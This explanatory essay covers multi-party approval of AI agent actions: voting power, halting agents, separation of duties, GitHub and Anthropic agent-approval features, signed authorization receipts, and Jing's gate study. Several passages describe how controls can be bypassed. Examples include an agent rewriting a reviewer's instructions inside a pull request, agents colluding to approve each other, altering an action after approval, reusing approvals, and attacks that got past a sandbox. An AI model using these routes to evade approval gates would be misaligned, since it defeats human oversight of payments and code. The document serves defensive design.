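Enlarging the Council in 1965 barely changed this. Gonit Sora's *Is it me, or is "Veto" starting to sound really good* puts the permanent members' combined share at 98.7% before the change and 98.14% after it. The elected members' combined share rose from 1.3% to 1.86%, but each one's share fell from 0.22% to 0.19% because their number grew from six to ten. Similarly, a company that adds more optional approvers to a pool probably won't weaken a mandatory approver much.

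These figures depend heavily on the choice of measure. The Banzhaf index ignores the order of voting and counts the winning coalitions that would lose if a given member left. Felsenthal and Machover's figures for the literal rule are 0.167 for a permanent member and 0.0165 for an elected member, a ratio of about ten to one. Both indices describe only how members divide power. They give three equal approvers a third each under both 2-of-3 and full concurrence, although four coalitions can release the payment under 2-of-3 and only one can under full concurrence.

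#### How abstention changed the rule

In practice, a permanent member that abstains does not block a resolution. Sievers and Daws (2020), in *Voting on resolution 2504 (2020), on Syrian humanitarian access*, trace this practice to April 1946, when the Soviet Union abstained on a resolution about Spain and the Council still declared it adopted. The states that became permanent members had earlier given the impression that substantive decisions would need a yes vote from each of them.

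The question reached the International Court of Justice when the Council asked for its opinion on South Africa's presence in Namibia. South Africa argued that the request was invalid because two permanent members had abstained. In *Legal Consequences for States of the Continued Presence of South Africa* (1971), the court rejected this argument, citing the Council's long and uniform practice, and wrote that to prevent adoption a permanent member "has only to cast a negative vote". Sievers and Daws regard this reading as definitive, but Felsenthal and Machover call it a *de facto* interpretation because it did not come from a legally binding authority. The text of Article 27(3) still mentions concurring votes.

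Under this practice, a resolution can pass without the approval of any permanent member. Resolution 344, on a Middle East conference, passed in 1973 with ten elected members in favour and none of the permanent ones. Resolution 2504, on aid to Syria, passed in 2020 with France as the only permanent member in favour. The Council therefore requires nine explicit approvals, but it requires only that no permanent member object.

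Felsenthal and Machover calculate that under the literal rule, an elected member could defeat about 10% of the winning combinations of votes by switching to no. Once abstention no longer blocks, the figure is about 30%, because a resolution may need elected members' votes to replace those of abstaining permanent members. The calculation assumes that a permanent member is equally likely to vote yes, vote no or abstain, which they admit is debatable, so the direction of the change is more reliable than its size. If a company lets its AI system act when a mandatory approver doesn't answer, the optional approvers similarly gain influence that the company may not have meant to give them.

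Security Council Report's *UN Security Council Working Methods* (2024) explains that the same fifteen members decide procedural matters by a 9-of-15 threshold with no veto. Under that rule, 9,949 coalitions can win instead of 848. Classifying a question as procedural therefore removes five vetoes, much as labelling a payment a "correction" removed two approvers from the agent's required set.

### Starting and stopping an AI agent

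Every rule about who can permit an action also determines who can prevent it, and the rule for preventing it is called the *dual* of the rule for permitting it. Under full concurrence, any one of the supplier payment's three approvers can block it. In Valentiner and Volić's definition, a coalition wins the dual game exactly when everyone outside it would together lose the original game. The treasury officer alone wins the dual game because the budget owner and the sanctions check cannot release the payment without the officer.

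Swapping every "and" with "or" in a formula, and vice versa, gives its dual. The rule that requires C and any two treasury officers becomes "C or any two treasury officers", which describes who can block the payment. Blocking a k-of-n threshold takes n − k + 1 approvers, so three people can block an action under a 3-of-5 rule and two can under a 2-of-3 rule. Each of these two rules is its own dual, because blocking the action takes as many people as approving it.

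Requiring every approver to agree means that any one of them can block an action, which matters most when the action is to stop something. Suppose a company lets its agent pay routine invoices overnight, but only after the budget owner, the treasury officer and a security manager have all agreed to start the run. An engineer then classifies halting the agent as another high-impact action and requires the same three approvals. At two in the morning, the treasury officer notices that the agent is paying invoices twice. The security manager agrees to halt it, but the budget owner is asleep, so the gate blocks the halt and the agent keeps paying.

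When all n approvers must agree both to start a payment run and to halt it, any one of them can prevent the run from starting or, once it has started, keep it going. Requiring full concurrence preserves whatever happens when nobody decides, which is inactivity before the run and further payments during it. A gate that fails closed on a halt request therefore leaves the agent running.

The company can avoid this by letting anyone who could have prevented the run end it, and by requiring all three approvals again to restart the agent. But a single mistaken or malicious manager can then interrupt the company's payments every night. Requiring two of the three managers to halt the agent would make this harder, but it would delay the halt whenever only one of them has noticed a problem.

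Whether one person should be able to halt an agent depends on what happens after it stops. Unpaid invoices can usually wait until morning, but stopping an agent that controls a data centre's cooling may damage the equipment if there is no backup. The company can also set different rules for a pause and a permanent shutdown. Any one manager could stop the agent from starting new payments, while deleting its records would still require all three, because nobody could undo the deletion.

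### When each approver judges several criteria

So far, each approver has given a single answer. Suppose instead that three reviewers each judge whether the company owes the invoice and whether the account belongs to the supplier. Each approves the payment only if the answer to both questions is yes.

| Reviewer | Invoice owed? | Supplier's account? | Approve payment? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | yes |
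| 2 | yes | no | no |
| 3 | no | yes | no |
| **Majority** | **yes** | **yes** | **no** |

A majority of reviewers accepts each criterion, but a majority rejects the payment. The gate releases the money if it takes a majority vote on each criterion and combines the results, but not if it takes a majority vote on the reviewers' final answers. Every reviewer has reasoned consistently, and the conflict comes only from how the gate combines their answers.

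The legal theorists Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager described this problem in courts in 1986, and it became known as the *doctrinal paradox*. In *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, List and Pettit (2002) retell a later version of Kornhauser and Sager's example. Three judges must decide whether a valid contract existed and whether the defendant broke it, and the defendant is liable only if both are true. With votes like those in the table, the defendant is liable if the court votes on each issue but not if it votes on the outcome.

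In a more extreme case from List and Pettit, three employees must decide whether to give up a pay rise to buy a safety device. Each would agree only if the danger is serious, the device works and the loss of pay is bearable. Each rejects a different one of these premises, so a majority accepts each premise even though all three employees oppose the purchase. Similarly, a gate that decides each checklist item by majority could release a payment that every reviewer would refuse.

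Courts can vote on the outcome, which respects the judges' final views, or on the issues, which provides a rationale for the decision (Mongin 2018, *Judgment Aggregation*). For an AI action that must meet every criterion, voting on the outcome is more cautious. Anyone who approves the payment also accepts both criteria, so a majority for the payment guarantees a majority for each criterion. But as the table shows, each criterion can have a majority even when the payment does not.

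Full concurrence removes the conflict. Let J(i, c) mean that reviewer i accepts criterion c. Then:

∀i ∀c J(i, c) is equivalent to ∀c ∀i J(i, c)

On the left, every reviewer accepts all the criteria, and on the right, every criterion is accepted by all the reviewers. Both mean that every cell under the two criteria contains a yes, so the gate can check the table by rows or by columns and get the same result. Two cells contain a no, so the payment stays blocked.

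This result might seem to contradict the impossibility theorems that grew out of the paradox. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief Merging and Judgment Aggregation* gives a version with four conditions. A method must work for whatever consistent judgments each person holds, produce a complete and consistent set of group judgments, decide each proposition only from people's judgments on that proposition, and keep any judgment that everyone shares. When the propositions are connected as they are here, only a dictatorship meets all four conditions.

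Requiring unanimity on every proposition avoids dictatorship by giving up completeness. The three reviewers do not unanimously accept either that the company owes the invoice or that it doesn't, so as a group they make no finding. The gate can work without a finding because it blocks the payment by default. But if the supplier asks why it hasn't been paid, the company can report only the reviewers' separate objections.

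The order of the quantifiers does matter when an action needs only one of several grounds. Suppose an agent may send a patient's records to an insurer if the patient has consented or a court has ordered it. One reviewer believes the patient consented but the court order is forged. The other believes the order is genuine but the patient never consented. Both approve the release, but on different grounds. If J(i, c) means that reviewer i accepts ground c, then ∀i ∃c J(i, c) is true while ∃c ∀i J(i, c) is false.

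Under the concurrence formula, the records are released, because the formula counts approvals of the action, not the reasons for them. If a hospital wants the reviewers to agree on a reason, it has to make that reason part of what they approve. For example, the agent could propose "release these records under this court order". The reviewer who thinks the order is forged would then refuse.

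## Who counts as a separate approver

The rules so far don't require each approval to come from a different party. Suppose the treasury officer goes on leave and the budget owner covers the post. The budget owner approves the €240,000 payment, switches to the treasury screen and approves it again. Once the sanctions check clears the payee, the concurrence formula is true, although only one person has looked at the payment.

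To prevent this, the company needs *distinctness*, which means the approvals come from different parties, none of whom is the proposer. Distinctness applies the wider principle of *separation of duties*, that no single party should control all the steps of a sensitive task. Simon and Zurko (1997), in *Separation of Duty in Role-Based Environments*, explain its purpose with purchase orders. An employee who can both create and approve orders can approve a fake one and keep the money. If different people must do the two steps, they would have to conspire to commit the fraud, which is riskier for everyone involved.

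But separating the steps does not ensure that anyone reviews the whole task. Li and Wang's *Beyond Separation of Duty* (2008) describes a company that shares classified documents with business partners. A coordinator receives a partner's request, a document administrator retrieves the file and prepares it, for example by removing names, and a coordinator sends it. If the coordinators and administrators are different people, nobody can complete the task alone. However, nobody is responsible for deciding whether the partner should get the document, and each person may assume that someone else has decided. The system's designer therefore requires approval from two managers before anyone retrieves the file. The designer also has the same coordinator receive the request and send the document, to give the partner better service.

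### Static, dynamic, object-based and history-based separation

Simon and Zurko collected the forms of separation earlier authors had proposed and added one of their own. The differences matter when an employee, Frank, is qualified both to confirm budgets and to check supplier accounts.

*Static* separation forbids Frank from ever being both a budget owner and a treasury officer, even in different departments. This is easy to check from a staff list, but Simon and Zurko consider it unrealistic because people often have legitimate reasons to act in both roles. They describe how Clark and Wilson's 1987 model for commercial systems gave each step of a process to a different person. A security administrator had to maintain the assignments by hand, which was difficult, so they rarely changed.

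*Dynamic* separation lets Frank hold both roles but restricts how he uses them. The simplest version only stops him from acting in both at the same time, so he can still approve the payment as budget owner at ten o'clock, change roles and approve it as treasury officer at eleven. Sandhu's 1988 notation prevents this by recording who performed each step of a transaction and requiring a different user for every step.

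Nash and Poland proposed *object-based* separation in 1990 after studying a portable device that businesses used to authorise transactions. Under their rule, nobody may act twice on the same object. Frank can confirm the budget for one invoice and check the account on another, but he cannot do both for the same invoice. The rule can be too strict. If Frank corrects a typing error in an invoice, he can no longer approve it, even when the company would allow it.

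Simon and Zurko's own addition, *history-based* separation, forbids anyone from performing *all* the actions in a task on the same object. Under this rule, Frank can correct the typing error and still confirm the budget, as long as somebody else performs another step. This is a problem for a concurrence requirement because, if an AI agent prepared the payment request, Frank could give both human approvals without breaking the rule.

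| Form | May Frank hold both roles? | May he give both approvals for one payment? |
|---|---|---|
| Static | No | No |
| Simple dynamic | Yes | Yes, if he changes roles in between |
| Object-based | Yes | No |
| History-based | Yes | Yes, if someone else performs another step |

A company that wants distinct approvers therefore has to forbid the same person from approving twice, rather than rely on the general term "separation of duties". The software can enforce this rule with the same records used for history-based separation. Simon and Zurko picture these records as a three-dimensional table showing whether each party has performed each action on each object.

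The records are useful only if the software can link accounts that belong to the same person. Simon and Zurko distinguish *users*, who are people, from *principals*, the identities they use in a system. One user may have several principals, so they recommend grouping all of a user's principals and separating duties between users. An employee today might have an ordinary account, an administrator's account and several AI agents that act on the employee's instructions. A gate that compares only account names would count each of these as a different party.

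### An algebra for who must take part

Li and Wang developed a notation that expresses which roles a task needs and whether one person may fill several of them. A formula in their notation, called a *term*, describes the sets of people who may carry out a task together. The simplest terms are a role, such as Manager, a list of named users, or All, which means any user. One person satisfies each of these. Two operators join terms:

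- A set X satisfies φ₁ ⊙ φ₂ if X = X₁ ∪ X₂, where X₁ satisfies φ₁ and X₂ satisfies φ₂.
- A set X satisfies φ₁ ⊗ φ₂ if the same is true and also X₁ ∩ X₂ = ∅.

Here φ₁ and φ₂ are any two terms, ∪ combines two sets, and ∩ gives the members they have in common. Both operators require some of the people to satisfy the first term and some to satisfy the second, but only ⊗ requires these to be different people.

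Suppose Alice is the only manager, and both Alice and Bob are clerks. The two operators then give different results:

| Who takes part | Manager ⊙ Clerk | Manager ⊗ Clerk |
|---|---|---|
| Alice | Satisfied | Not satisfied |
| Bob | Not satisfied | Not satisfied |
| Alice and Bob | Satisfied | Satisfied |

Alice alone satisfies Manager ⊙ Clerk because X₁ and X₂ can both be {Alice}. She cannot satisfy Manager ⊗ Clerk alone because {Alice} cannot be split into two non-empty sets that share no members. Bob alone satisfies neither because he is not a manager. Together they satisfy both, with Alice as the manager and Bob as the clerk.

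If Alice were not a clerk, both terms would require two people, and the company might never notice that it had written the weaker one. If someone later added her to the clerks, she could satisfy Manager ⊙ Clerk alone, even though nobody had edited the policy. Like ⊙, the "and" in the concurrence formula lets one person fill both roles, as does the joint principal that one manager could satisfy by belonging to both the finance and treasury groups.

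#### Extra people

Everyone in the set must help to satisfy some part of the term. If a third clerk, Carl, joins Alice and Bob, the three of them do not satisfy Manager ⊗ Clerk. Li and Wang chose this definition because an instruction such as "this needs two accountants" can mean three different things, and they wanted to express each of them:

- Exactly two accountants and nobody else: Accountant ⊗ Accountant
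- Two accountants, with anyone else welcome: (Accountant ⊗ Accountant) ⊙ All⁺
- Two or more people, all of them accountants: Accountant ⊗ Accountant⁺

The ⁺ means "one or more people who each satisfy this". The second version suits most approvals, because an extra approval should not block a payment. The other two make sense when taking part is a risk, such as when everyone involved will read a confidential file.

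#### The supplier payment as a term

Two more symbols are enough to write the supplier payment's rule. The symbol ⊓ requires the same set of people to satisfy both terms, and ¬ excludes a person. Suppose an employee named Erin told the agent to get the supplier paid. Let P be the set {agent, Erin}, Budget the budget owners, Treasury the treasury officers, and "sanctions service" the account under which the automated check reports its results. The rule is then:

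((Budget ⊓ ¬P) ⊗ (Treasury ⊓ ¬P) ⊗ {sanctions service}) ⊙ All⁺

The payment needs approval from a budget owner, a different person who is a treasury officer, and the sanctions service. Neither Erin nor the agent can give the first two approvals. The final part lets other people approve as well without affecting the result.

Suppose Erin and Frank are budget owners, and Frank and Grace are treasury officers. If the sanctions service has cleared the payee, the possible human approvals lead to these results:

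| Who has approved | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Frank and Grace | Release | Frank fills the budget place and Grace the treasury place |
| Frank | Block | Frank can fill only one place |
| Erin and Grace | Block | Erin is in P, so nobody fills the budget place |
| Erin, Frank and Grace | Release | Erin's approval is extra |

A gate can get the first row wrong if it assigns people to places as their approvals arrive. If Frank approves first and the gate puts him in the treasury place, Grace cannot fill the budget place, and the gate blocks a valid payment. Li and Wang's method avoids this by linking each person to every place they could fill, then finding the largest set of links in which no person or place appears twice. Here it matches Frank to budget and Grace to treasury, regardless of who approves first.

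Deciding whether a set of people satisfies the policy is *NP-complete* for arbitrary terms, so no known method is fast in every case. Li and Wang prove that a fast method exists for a large class of restricted terms, including the term for the supplier payment.

The term describes who took part but not what each person did. If the company applied it to everyone who had worked on the payment, Grace could count as the treasury approver by typing in the account number without checking it. For a concurrence requirement, the gate should apply the term only to parties whose approvals it has recorded.

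### Mutually exclusive roles and the cost of checking them

A company can enforce separation while payments are under way or before they begin. With *dynamic enforcement*, it records who has performed each step and checks the next person against that history. With *static enforcement*, it arranges permissions in advance so that any group able to complete the task already satisfies the policy, and the gate has nothing to check at the time of payment.

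Checking such an arrangement directly can take a lot of work. If the policy requires at least five people for a task, an auditor must show that no group of four has all the necessary permissions between them. A company with 1,000 employees has about 41 billion groups of four, far too many to try one by one. Li and Wang cite a proof that this problem is *coNP-complete* in general. Finding a single group of four with all the permissions is enough to show that the arrangement is unsafe, but no known method quickly confirms safety in every case. The difficulty depends partly on how many people the policy requires. For a two-person rule, the auditor only has to check that no individual has all the permissions.

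Most companies enforce separation indirectly, through *mutually exclusive roles*. They declare that nobody may be both a budget owner and a treasury officer, and the auditor checks the staff list for anyone who is both. This check is quick, but such constraints usually forbid more than the policy does. Suppose a task has three steps, each with its own role, and the policy requires only that at least two people take part. Frank could safely hold two of the three roles, but if the company makes every pair of roles exclusive, he can hold only one. Li and Wang also report that for some separation policies, no set of such constraints is an exact match.

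Static enforcement is a poor way to exclude the proposer, because the proposer changes from one payment to the next. Erin should not approve a payment she asked for, but she may be a suitable approver for someone else's. Mutually exclusive roles could exclude her only by barring everyone who instructs agents from approving anything, and that group may soon include the whole finance department. The set P has to come from the record of each payment, so this part of the rule needs dynamic enforcement. The company must also check whether enough eligible people remain after each exclusion.

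### Whether the person who instructed an agent may approve its work

When an employee writes a payment request, a rule against approving one's own work is enough to bring in a second person. But if Erin decides to make a payment and an AI agent writes the request, the agent may be the only listed author. Erin can then approve her own decision without breaking the rule.

Software teams have faced this problem on GitHub, a service that stores and manages code. A programmer proposes a change through a *pull request*, which colleagues can review before the change joins the main code. Administrators can require a set number of approvals, and authors cannot approve their own pull requests. OpenSSF, a foundation that works on open-source software security, recommends such a ban on the grounds of separation of duties.

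GitHub's coding agent, Copilot, can write a pull request after someone describes the task. GitHub's *Review output from Copilot* tells the person who receives the finished work that their approval won't count toward the number required. An earlier version of GitHub's instructions specified that this applies to whoever asked Copilot to create the pull request. GitHub's *Approving a pull request with required reviews* says instead that a person who assigned the task to Copilot cannot approve the result at all. Under either version, if a project requires one approval, someone other than the person who gave the instructions has to provide it.

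There is a reasonable case for letting that person approve. Erin knows which goods she ordered and what the supplier quoted, so she may be the best person to notice that the agent has entered the wrong amount. But her approval gives no protection if her instruction was the mistake, or if she is sharing the money with the supplier. GitHub's rule still has the person who gave the instruction check the work thoroughly, but doesn't count their approval. A company could do the same for payments by asking Erin to confirm the details before the request goes to the approvers and keeping her in P.

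P may need more than two members. Suppose Grace notices an error in the agent's request and corrects the account number. She has chosen the most sensitive detail of the payment, so if she also approves it, nobody has checked her correction. The equivalent case in code is covered by GitLab's *Merge request approval settings*, according to which people who have added changes to a proposal can still approve it by default, but an administrator can turn this off. Similarly, if Erin's agent passes the task to a second agent, P should include Erin and both agents. The gate can identify all three only if each request includes a record of who instructed whom.

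### Rules against self-approval for AI systems

*ContextNest* (Sulpovar, Konsynski and colleagues, 2026) applies a formal rule against self-approval to AI systems, but it concerns the documents agents read, not the actions they take. It describes software for storing policies and other reference documents so that agents use only approved versions. The motivating example is a procurement agent that approves a vendor under a risk policy the company had replaced a year earlier.

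The rule covers the moment when a draft becomes available to agents. For any version v with author α(v), the person or system that publishes it must satisfy:

principal ≠ α(v)

Even someone with authority to approve documents cannot publish a version they wrote. The software enforces this in the code that changes a document's status, so a user cannot avoid the rule by altering the interface or using a different program. The rule applies only in what Sulpovar and colleagues call governed mode. The default, ungoverned mode, approves new documents automatically and suits a person working alone.

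The inequality compares two identities, usually email addresses. If Erin's agent has its own address and drafts a new purchasing policy on her instructions, Erin can publish it because her address differs from the agent's. GitHub's rule, unlike the inequality, covers this situation. The comparison also applies to only one version at a time. If Erin writes version 3 and Bob corrects a comma to make version 4, Erin can approve version 4 even though she wrote nearly all of it.

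Control over the documents that approvers consult can also affect what they approve. If the approvers of the supplier payment consult a policy on acceptable suppliers, and the agent that proposes payments can publish changes to that policy, the agent can influence every later decision without approving any payments.

### Whether two copies of one model are two approvers

A company could run two copies of the same AI model, give each an account and a treasury role, and require both to approve. This would satisfy Li and Wang's ⊗ operator, because the two accounts count as different users. The second copy may protect against some failures but not others.

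If two copies of a model run on separate machines with separate signing keys, a thief who steals one key still cannot produce the other copy's approval. The second copy protects against key theft much as a second person would. But if both copies read their instructions from one shared file, anyone who can edit that file controls both approvals. A forged invoice that deceives the first copy may well deceive the second, because similar models tend to share errors.

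Help Net Security's *GitHub Copilot brings multiple AI reviewers to the same code change* (2026) reports that GitHub tested OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 as code reviewers on 219 proposed changes to open-source projects. With a budget of $3 per review, the two models together caught 66.2% of critical bugs, while the best setup with only one model caught 61.3%. Using a different model gave a modest gain in this test, and the pair still missed about a third of the critical bugs. A second copy of the same model can also help, because separate runs can find different bugs. The figures are GitHub's own, and they measure how well the models find bugs, which is easier to score than whether they would have refused the right changes.

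A change can also have several AI reviewers without needing approval from each one. The cheapest tier of GitHub's review service uses four reviewers and publishes a finding only when enough of them report it, so the programmer may never hear about a bug that only one reviewer notices. Under a concurrence requirement, that one reviewer could block the change.

### Whether agents may approve one another

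Anthropic launched a set of code review agents in November 2026. Help Net Security's *Claude Ship gives AI a seat on both sides of code review* (2026) describes one agent that reviews a pull request and another, called PR Steward, that fixes the problems. A third, Claude Approvals, can approve the change if the team's policy permits it. PR Steward cannot approve or merge anything. In Simon and Zurko's terms, this is static separation between the agent that edits and the agent that approves.

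A change can go from pull request to finished code without human involvement if a suitable policy is in place and GitHub's automatic merging is turned on, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic launches Claude Ship, an AI agent that can approve code changes* (2026). Claude models may write, repair, review and approve the code. The separate roles stop one agent from skipping a step, but a weakness in the underlying model could affect every step.

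The team decides where it accepts this risk. The policy file described in Anthropic's *Claude Approvals* can set how many people must approve changes to each part of the code and where Claude may approve. If several rules apply to a change, the strictest one governs. Spargo (2026) reports in *Anthropic launches Claude Ship to let AI agents approve code* that Anthropic's internal policy may require no human approvals for changes to written instructions, one for ordinary product changes and two for the riskiest. Spargo also reports that a team can choose whether a change's author counts toward the required number of people. If the author counts, the change gets one fewer independent reviewer than the required number.

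An approving agent is not separate from the proposer if the proposer can rewrite the approver's instructions. GitHub says Copilot's reviewer reads a project's custom instructions from the version of the code that contains the proposed changes. This lets programmers test new instructions before adopting them, and it does little harm while the reviewer only comments. But once Copilot's approval counts, a coding agent could propose a faulty change and, in the same pull request, tell the reviewer to ignore that kind of fault. Claude Approvals reads its policy from the project's default branch, normally the main version of the code, so a pull request cannot loosen the policy used to judge it.

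Two agents that regularly approve each other's proposals comply with a rule against self-approval, but each controls what the other can do. People in this position could collude. Clark and Wilson suggested choosing the people for each operation at random, so that conspirators could succeed only if they happened to be chosen together. Simon and Zurko describe a similar practice in the system that Nash and Poland studied, which selected a few officers from each of two separate groups every day. A company could also assign approving agents at random, which would stop the proposing agent from choosing a lenient one. Random assignment would help much less if every agent in the pool ran on the same model and would accept the same bad request.

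These cases suggest minimum conditions for letting one agent approve another's action. The approving agent needs its own credentials, and the proposing agent must have no control over the approver's instructions or selection. These conditions would stop a single hijacked agent from approving its own payment, but two agents would still not replace two people when the €240,000 payment depends on a forged document that both agents accept as genuine.

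### Whether an automated check counts as an approver

The sanctions check has counted as an approver from the start, and few people would object to that. Its task is narrow, and a person doing the same work all day would probably make more mistakes. A language model that judges whether a change is safe to approve has a much broader task, and its answer can depend on text the proposer wrote.

The main argument for counting an automated reviewer's approval is that people can't keep up. In ITPro's *Anthropic's new Claude Ship service hands the reins to agents*, Anthropic argues that human approval of every change was manageable when people wrote every line, but agents now write most of the code on one of its teams. ITPro adds that half of developers say they don't check AI-generated code, because it takes longer than checking a colleague's. If so, people already approve much of this code without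 checking it, and an automated review that runs may be better.

Anthropic reports that this team merged more than twice as many pull requests between June and September, while the share it later had to reverse fell by over 40%. The Tech Portal notes that nobody has independently checked these figures. Claude's review was only one layer of the team's process, so the improvement may have other causes. The reversal rate also leaves out problems that nobody noticed. Anthropic warns that the service may miss bugs and security vulnerabilities, and it advises most customers to begin in a mode that only reports what the agent would have approved.

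The argument against counting automated approvals predates these agents. GitHub (2022) added a setting to stop its automation service, GitHub Actions, from approving pull requests. Without it, a programmer could write a script that approved the programmer's own change under a different account name. This satisfied the approval requirement even though no other user had reviewed the code. GitHub left such approvals enabled by default to avoid breaking existing projects, so administrators had to turn them off.

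GitHub has since allowed its own AI reviewer to approve changes, though this time the feature is off by default. In September, GitHub announced that administrators can let Copilot's approval count toward the required number and can limit it to certain files (*Copilot code review can now approve pull requests*, 2026). A few days earlier, GitHub (2026) had extended Copilot's reviews to pull requests written by bots, including GitHub's own coding agent. The September announcement does not exclude those pull requests from Copilot's approval. If GitHub lets Copilot approve them, an employee could have the coding agent write a change and Copilot approve it. The earlier rule would still stop the employee from approving the change, but it would no longer bring in a second person.

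Much of the disagreement disappears once a company specifies whether the automated approval is an extra requirement or a substitute for a person. Li and Wang's notation shows the difference. Let Person be the role that all human approvers hold, and Check the role that the automated reviewers hold:

- Extra requirement: Person ⊗ Person ⊗ Check
- Substitute: (Person ⊔ Check) ⊗ (Person ⊔ Check)

The symbol ⊔ means "either". The first term always requires two people, and the check can only block actions that they would have permitted. Even a poor check cannot let through a payment they would have stopped, unless they become careless because they expect it to catch errors. The second term requires any two approvals. With one automated reviewer, at least one approval must still come from a person, but if the company adds a second, the action can go ahead with no human approval, even though the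 rule hasn't changed.

An automated check has even more influence when it decides whether the required approvers include a person. Thomas, in *GitHub Copilot généralise les autorisations assistées dans ses outils de développement*, describes a mode that GitHub made generally available in October 2026. When an agent asks to run a command, open a file or visit a web address, a language model assesses the request. If the model classes the action as clearly safe, the agent can proceed at once. Otherwise, it waits for a person. If the model wrongly classes a dangerous command as safe, no human approver sees the command before it runs.

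## What each approval covers and how it is checked

Suppose the agent mistypes the supplier payment as €24,000, and the budget owner approves it. The agent then corrects the amount to €240,000, and the treasury officer approves that. Both have said yes, but they have not concurred, because neither amount has both approvals. A gate that records only "budget owner: yes" beside a request number cannot detect the mismatch, and will release whatever amount the request contains when the last approval arrives.

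The treasury officer's approval of €240,000 does not cover a payment of €24,000. The officer approved the settlement of an invoice, and a part payment could leave the company in breach of its contract. If the approvers would accept any amount up to a limit, the agent can propose a payment up to that limit for both to approve.

### The European rule on amount and payee

European payment law deals with a similar problem for a single payer. If a one-time code confirms only the customer's identity, a criminal can change the payee after the customer enters the code and still use it. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) therefore adds a requirement called *dynamic linking* to the identity checks for remote electronic payments. Under Article 5, the payer must know the amount and the payee, and the code must be specific to both. The payment provider may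 accept the code only for the amount and payee the payer originally agreed to.

In *What proof of human presence must mean*, Gervais calls this a working precedent for approving agents' actions. It is an opinion piece and he runs a technology company, but the comparison is good. He suggests that companies test an approval system by getting a valid approval, changing the destination and checking that the system refuses the action.

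When a payment's final amount is unknown at the start, the regulation also requires the authentication to be specific to the maximum amount the payer has accepted. According to a question and answer from the European Banking Authority (EBA), the authentication for a batch of payments must be specific to the total amount and to the payees. This wording does not mention how the total is divided. If a batch contains €240,000 for one supplier and €24,000 for another, swapping the two amounts changes neither the total nor the list of payees.

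An approval has to cover every detail that could change the effect of the agent's action. For the supplier payment, the amount and payee are not enough, because an approval linked only to those two details could be used to pay a different invoice for the same sum. Other actions, such as deleting records or publishing a page, have no amount or payee.

### From proposal to release

Schrock (2026), in *Authorization Receipts for High-Risk Agent Actions*, describes a way to do this for any kind of action. His draft on approval by several people builds on it. For the supplier payment, the process has five steps:

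1. **Fix the details.** The software writes the action as a structured record. In Schrock's example, a wire transfer of $2.4 million, the record contains the type of action, the system it affects, the amount, the currency, the beneficiary's account, the agent that proposed it, the policy that governs it and the time of the request. Two programs might write the same fields in a different order, so the draft converts every record to one standard form.
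2. **Compute a digest.** A public function called SHA-256 turns the record into a number of fixed length, the *digest*. The same record always gives the same digest, while changing €24,000 to €240,000 gives a completely different one. Two records could share a digest in principle, but nobody knows a practical way to find such a pair.
3. **Collect signatures.** Each approver reads the details and signs a short statement containing the digest. The approver's device makes the signature with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. The service that passes requests around does not have the private key, so it cannot forge the approval.
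4. **Recheck at the gate.** The gate computes the digest again from the payment it is about to send and compares it with the digest in each signed statement. The budget owner's approval of €24,000 fails here.
5. **Use the approval once.** The gate marks the approvals as used in the same indivisible operation in which it accepts them. If it accepted them first and marked them later, two copies of the request arriving together could both get through.

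Besides the digest, the signed statement identifies the approver, the gate that may accept it and the exact version of the approval policy. It also has an expiry time, fifteen minutes after issue in Schrock's example. If the company tightens its policy after Frank signs, his approval no longer counts, because the gate compares the policy version he signed with the current one. If the gate cannot get information it needs, such as whether Frank's key is still valid, it must block the action.

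Even approvals of the same record can come from different attempts. Suppose approvals last two days. On Monday the agent requests the payment and Frank approves it, but Grace does not answer. On Tuesday the agent submits the same record again. Grace approves it, but Frank doesn't, because he has learned that the goods never arrived. Frank's Monday approval and Grace's Tuesday approval both cover the right digest, so together they look like full agreement. To prevent this, Schrock requires all approvers in an attempt to sign the same random number, which identifies that attempt. The gate or another component it trusts must issue the number, because an agent that could choose it could give both attempts the same one.

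The gate can enforce single use only if it has access to the record of used approvals. If the company runs two payment gates with separate records, each might accept the same approval once, so they need to share one record. If the bank does not reply after the gate sends a payment, the money may or may not have moved, and sending it again could pay the supplier twice. The draft rules out retrying without knowing which, so the company has to check with the bank first.

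These safeguards protect the payment only if the agent cannot make it without passing the check. In the strongest arrangement Schrock describes, the payment system itself checks the approvals. A separate checking program in front of that system also protects against a confused or hijacked agent, but whoever controls the program's code can bypass it. In the weakest arrangement, payments do not depend on the signatures, which serve only as a record for auditors.

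### What happens without the last two steps

Jing (2026), in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, measured what happens without rechecking the action and recording each use of an approval. Jing built a system that sits between an agent and a computer's operating system. One component drafts actions, a policy gate decides on them, an executor runs the ones that pass, and an auditor reviews the log.

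The 313 test cases included 54 ordinary tasks, 74 openly dangerous operations and 122 attempts to get a forbidden operation past the gate. Another 31 involved changing an action after approval or misusing an approval, and the remaining 32 introduced faults such as a missing policy file. Jing compared eight variants of the system, from an agent with no controls to the full design inside a *sandbox*, a restriction the operating system places on what a program can change.

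The first implementation computed a digest of the agent's description of the task but not of the file of commands that would run, so the agent could get approval, change the file and still run it. When Jing tried seven such changes on a real machine, two deleted a decoy file. None of the seven ran after Jing linked the approval to the file's exact bytes. In the main test, having the executor check those bytes just before running the file raised the share of blocked cases in the group of 31 from 61.3% to 90.3%.

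The supplier payment could have the same gap if the approvers signed "pay invoice 8841" and the account number was stored in a separate bank file. Their signatures would remain valid even if someone changed the number in that file. The digest has to cover the instruction that the bank will receive.

A later version of Jing's system still sometimes let an agent reuse an approval. It blocked 77.8% of reuse attempts, and 100% after each approval was limited to a single use. The flaw had been hard to notice because reused approvals appeared in the log as ordinary passes, and only a test that replayed an approval revealed it. In the corrected version, the executor itself records that an approval has been used, and the approval stays invalid even if a later step fails.

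The full system with the sandbox also refused 6 of the 54 ordinary tasks, a false-rejection rate of 11.1%. With so few tasks, the 95% confidence interval runs from 5.2% to 22.2%. The original figure was 11 tasks, or 20.4%, but Jing found that five of those refusals came from an error in the model of the sandbox. The policy gate permitted the other six tasks, but the sandbox blocked them because the two had different lists of where the agent could write, not because approvals were checked more strictly.

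Jing, an independent researcher, is the preprint's only author and designed both the system and the test. All the runs took place on one Windows computer. The results for the full system come mostly from a model of how the sandbox behaves, and the model was unreliable on individual cases. When Jing ran a subset of the attacks in the real sandbox, five succeeded, and none was among the five the model had predicted.

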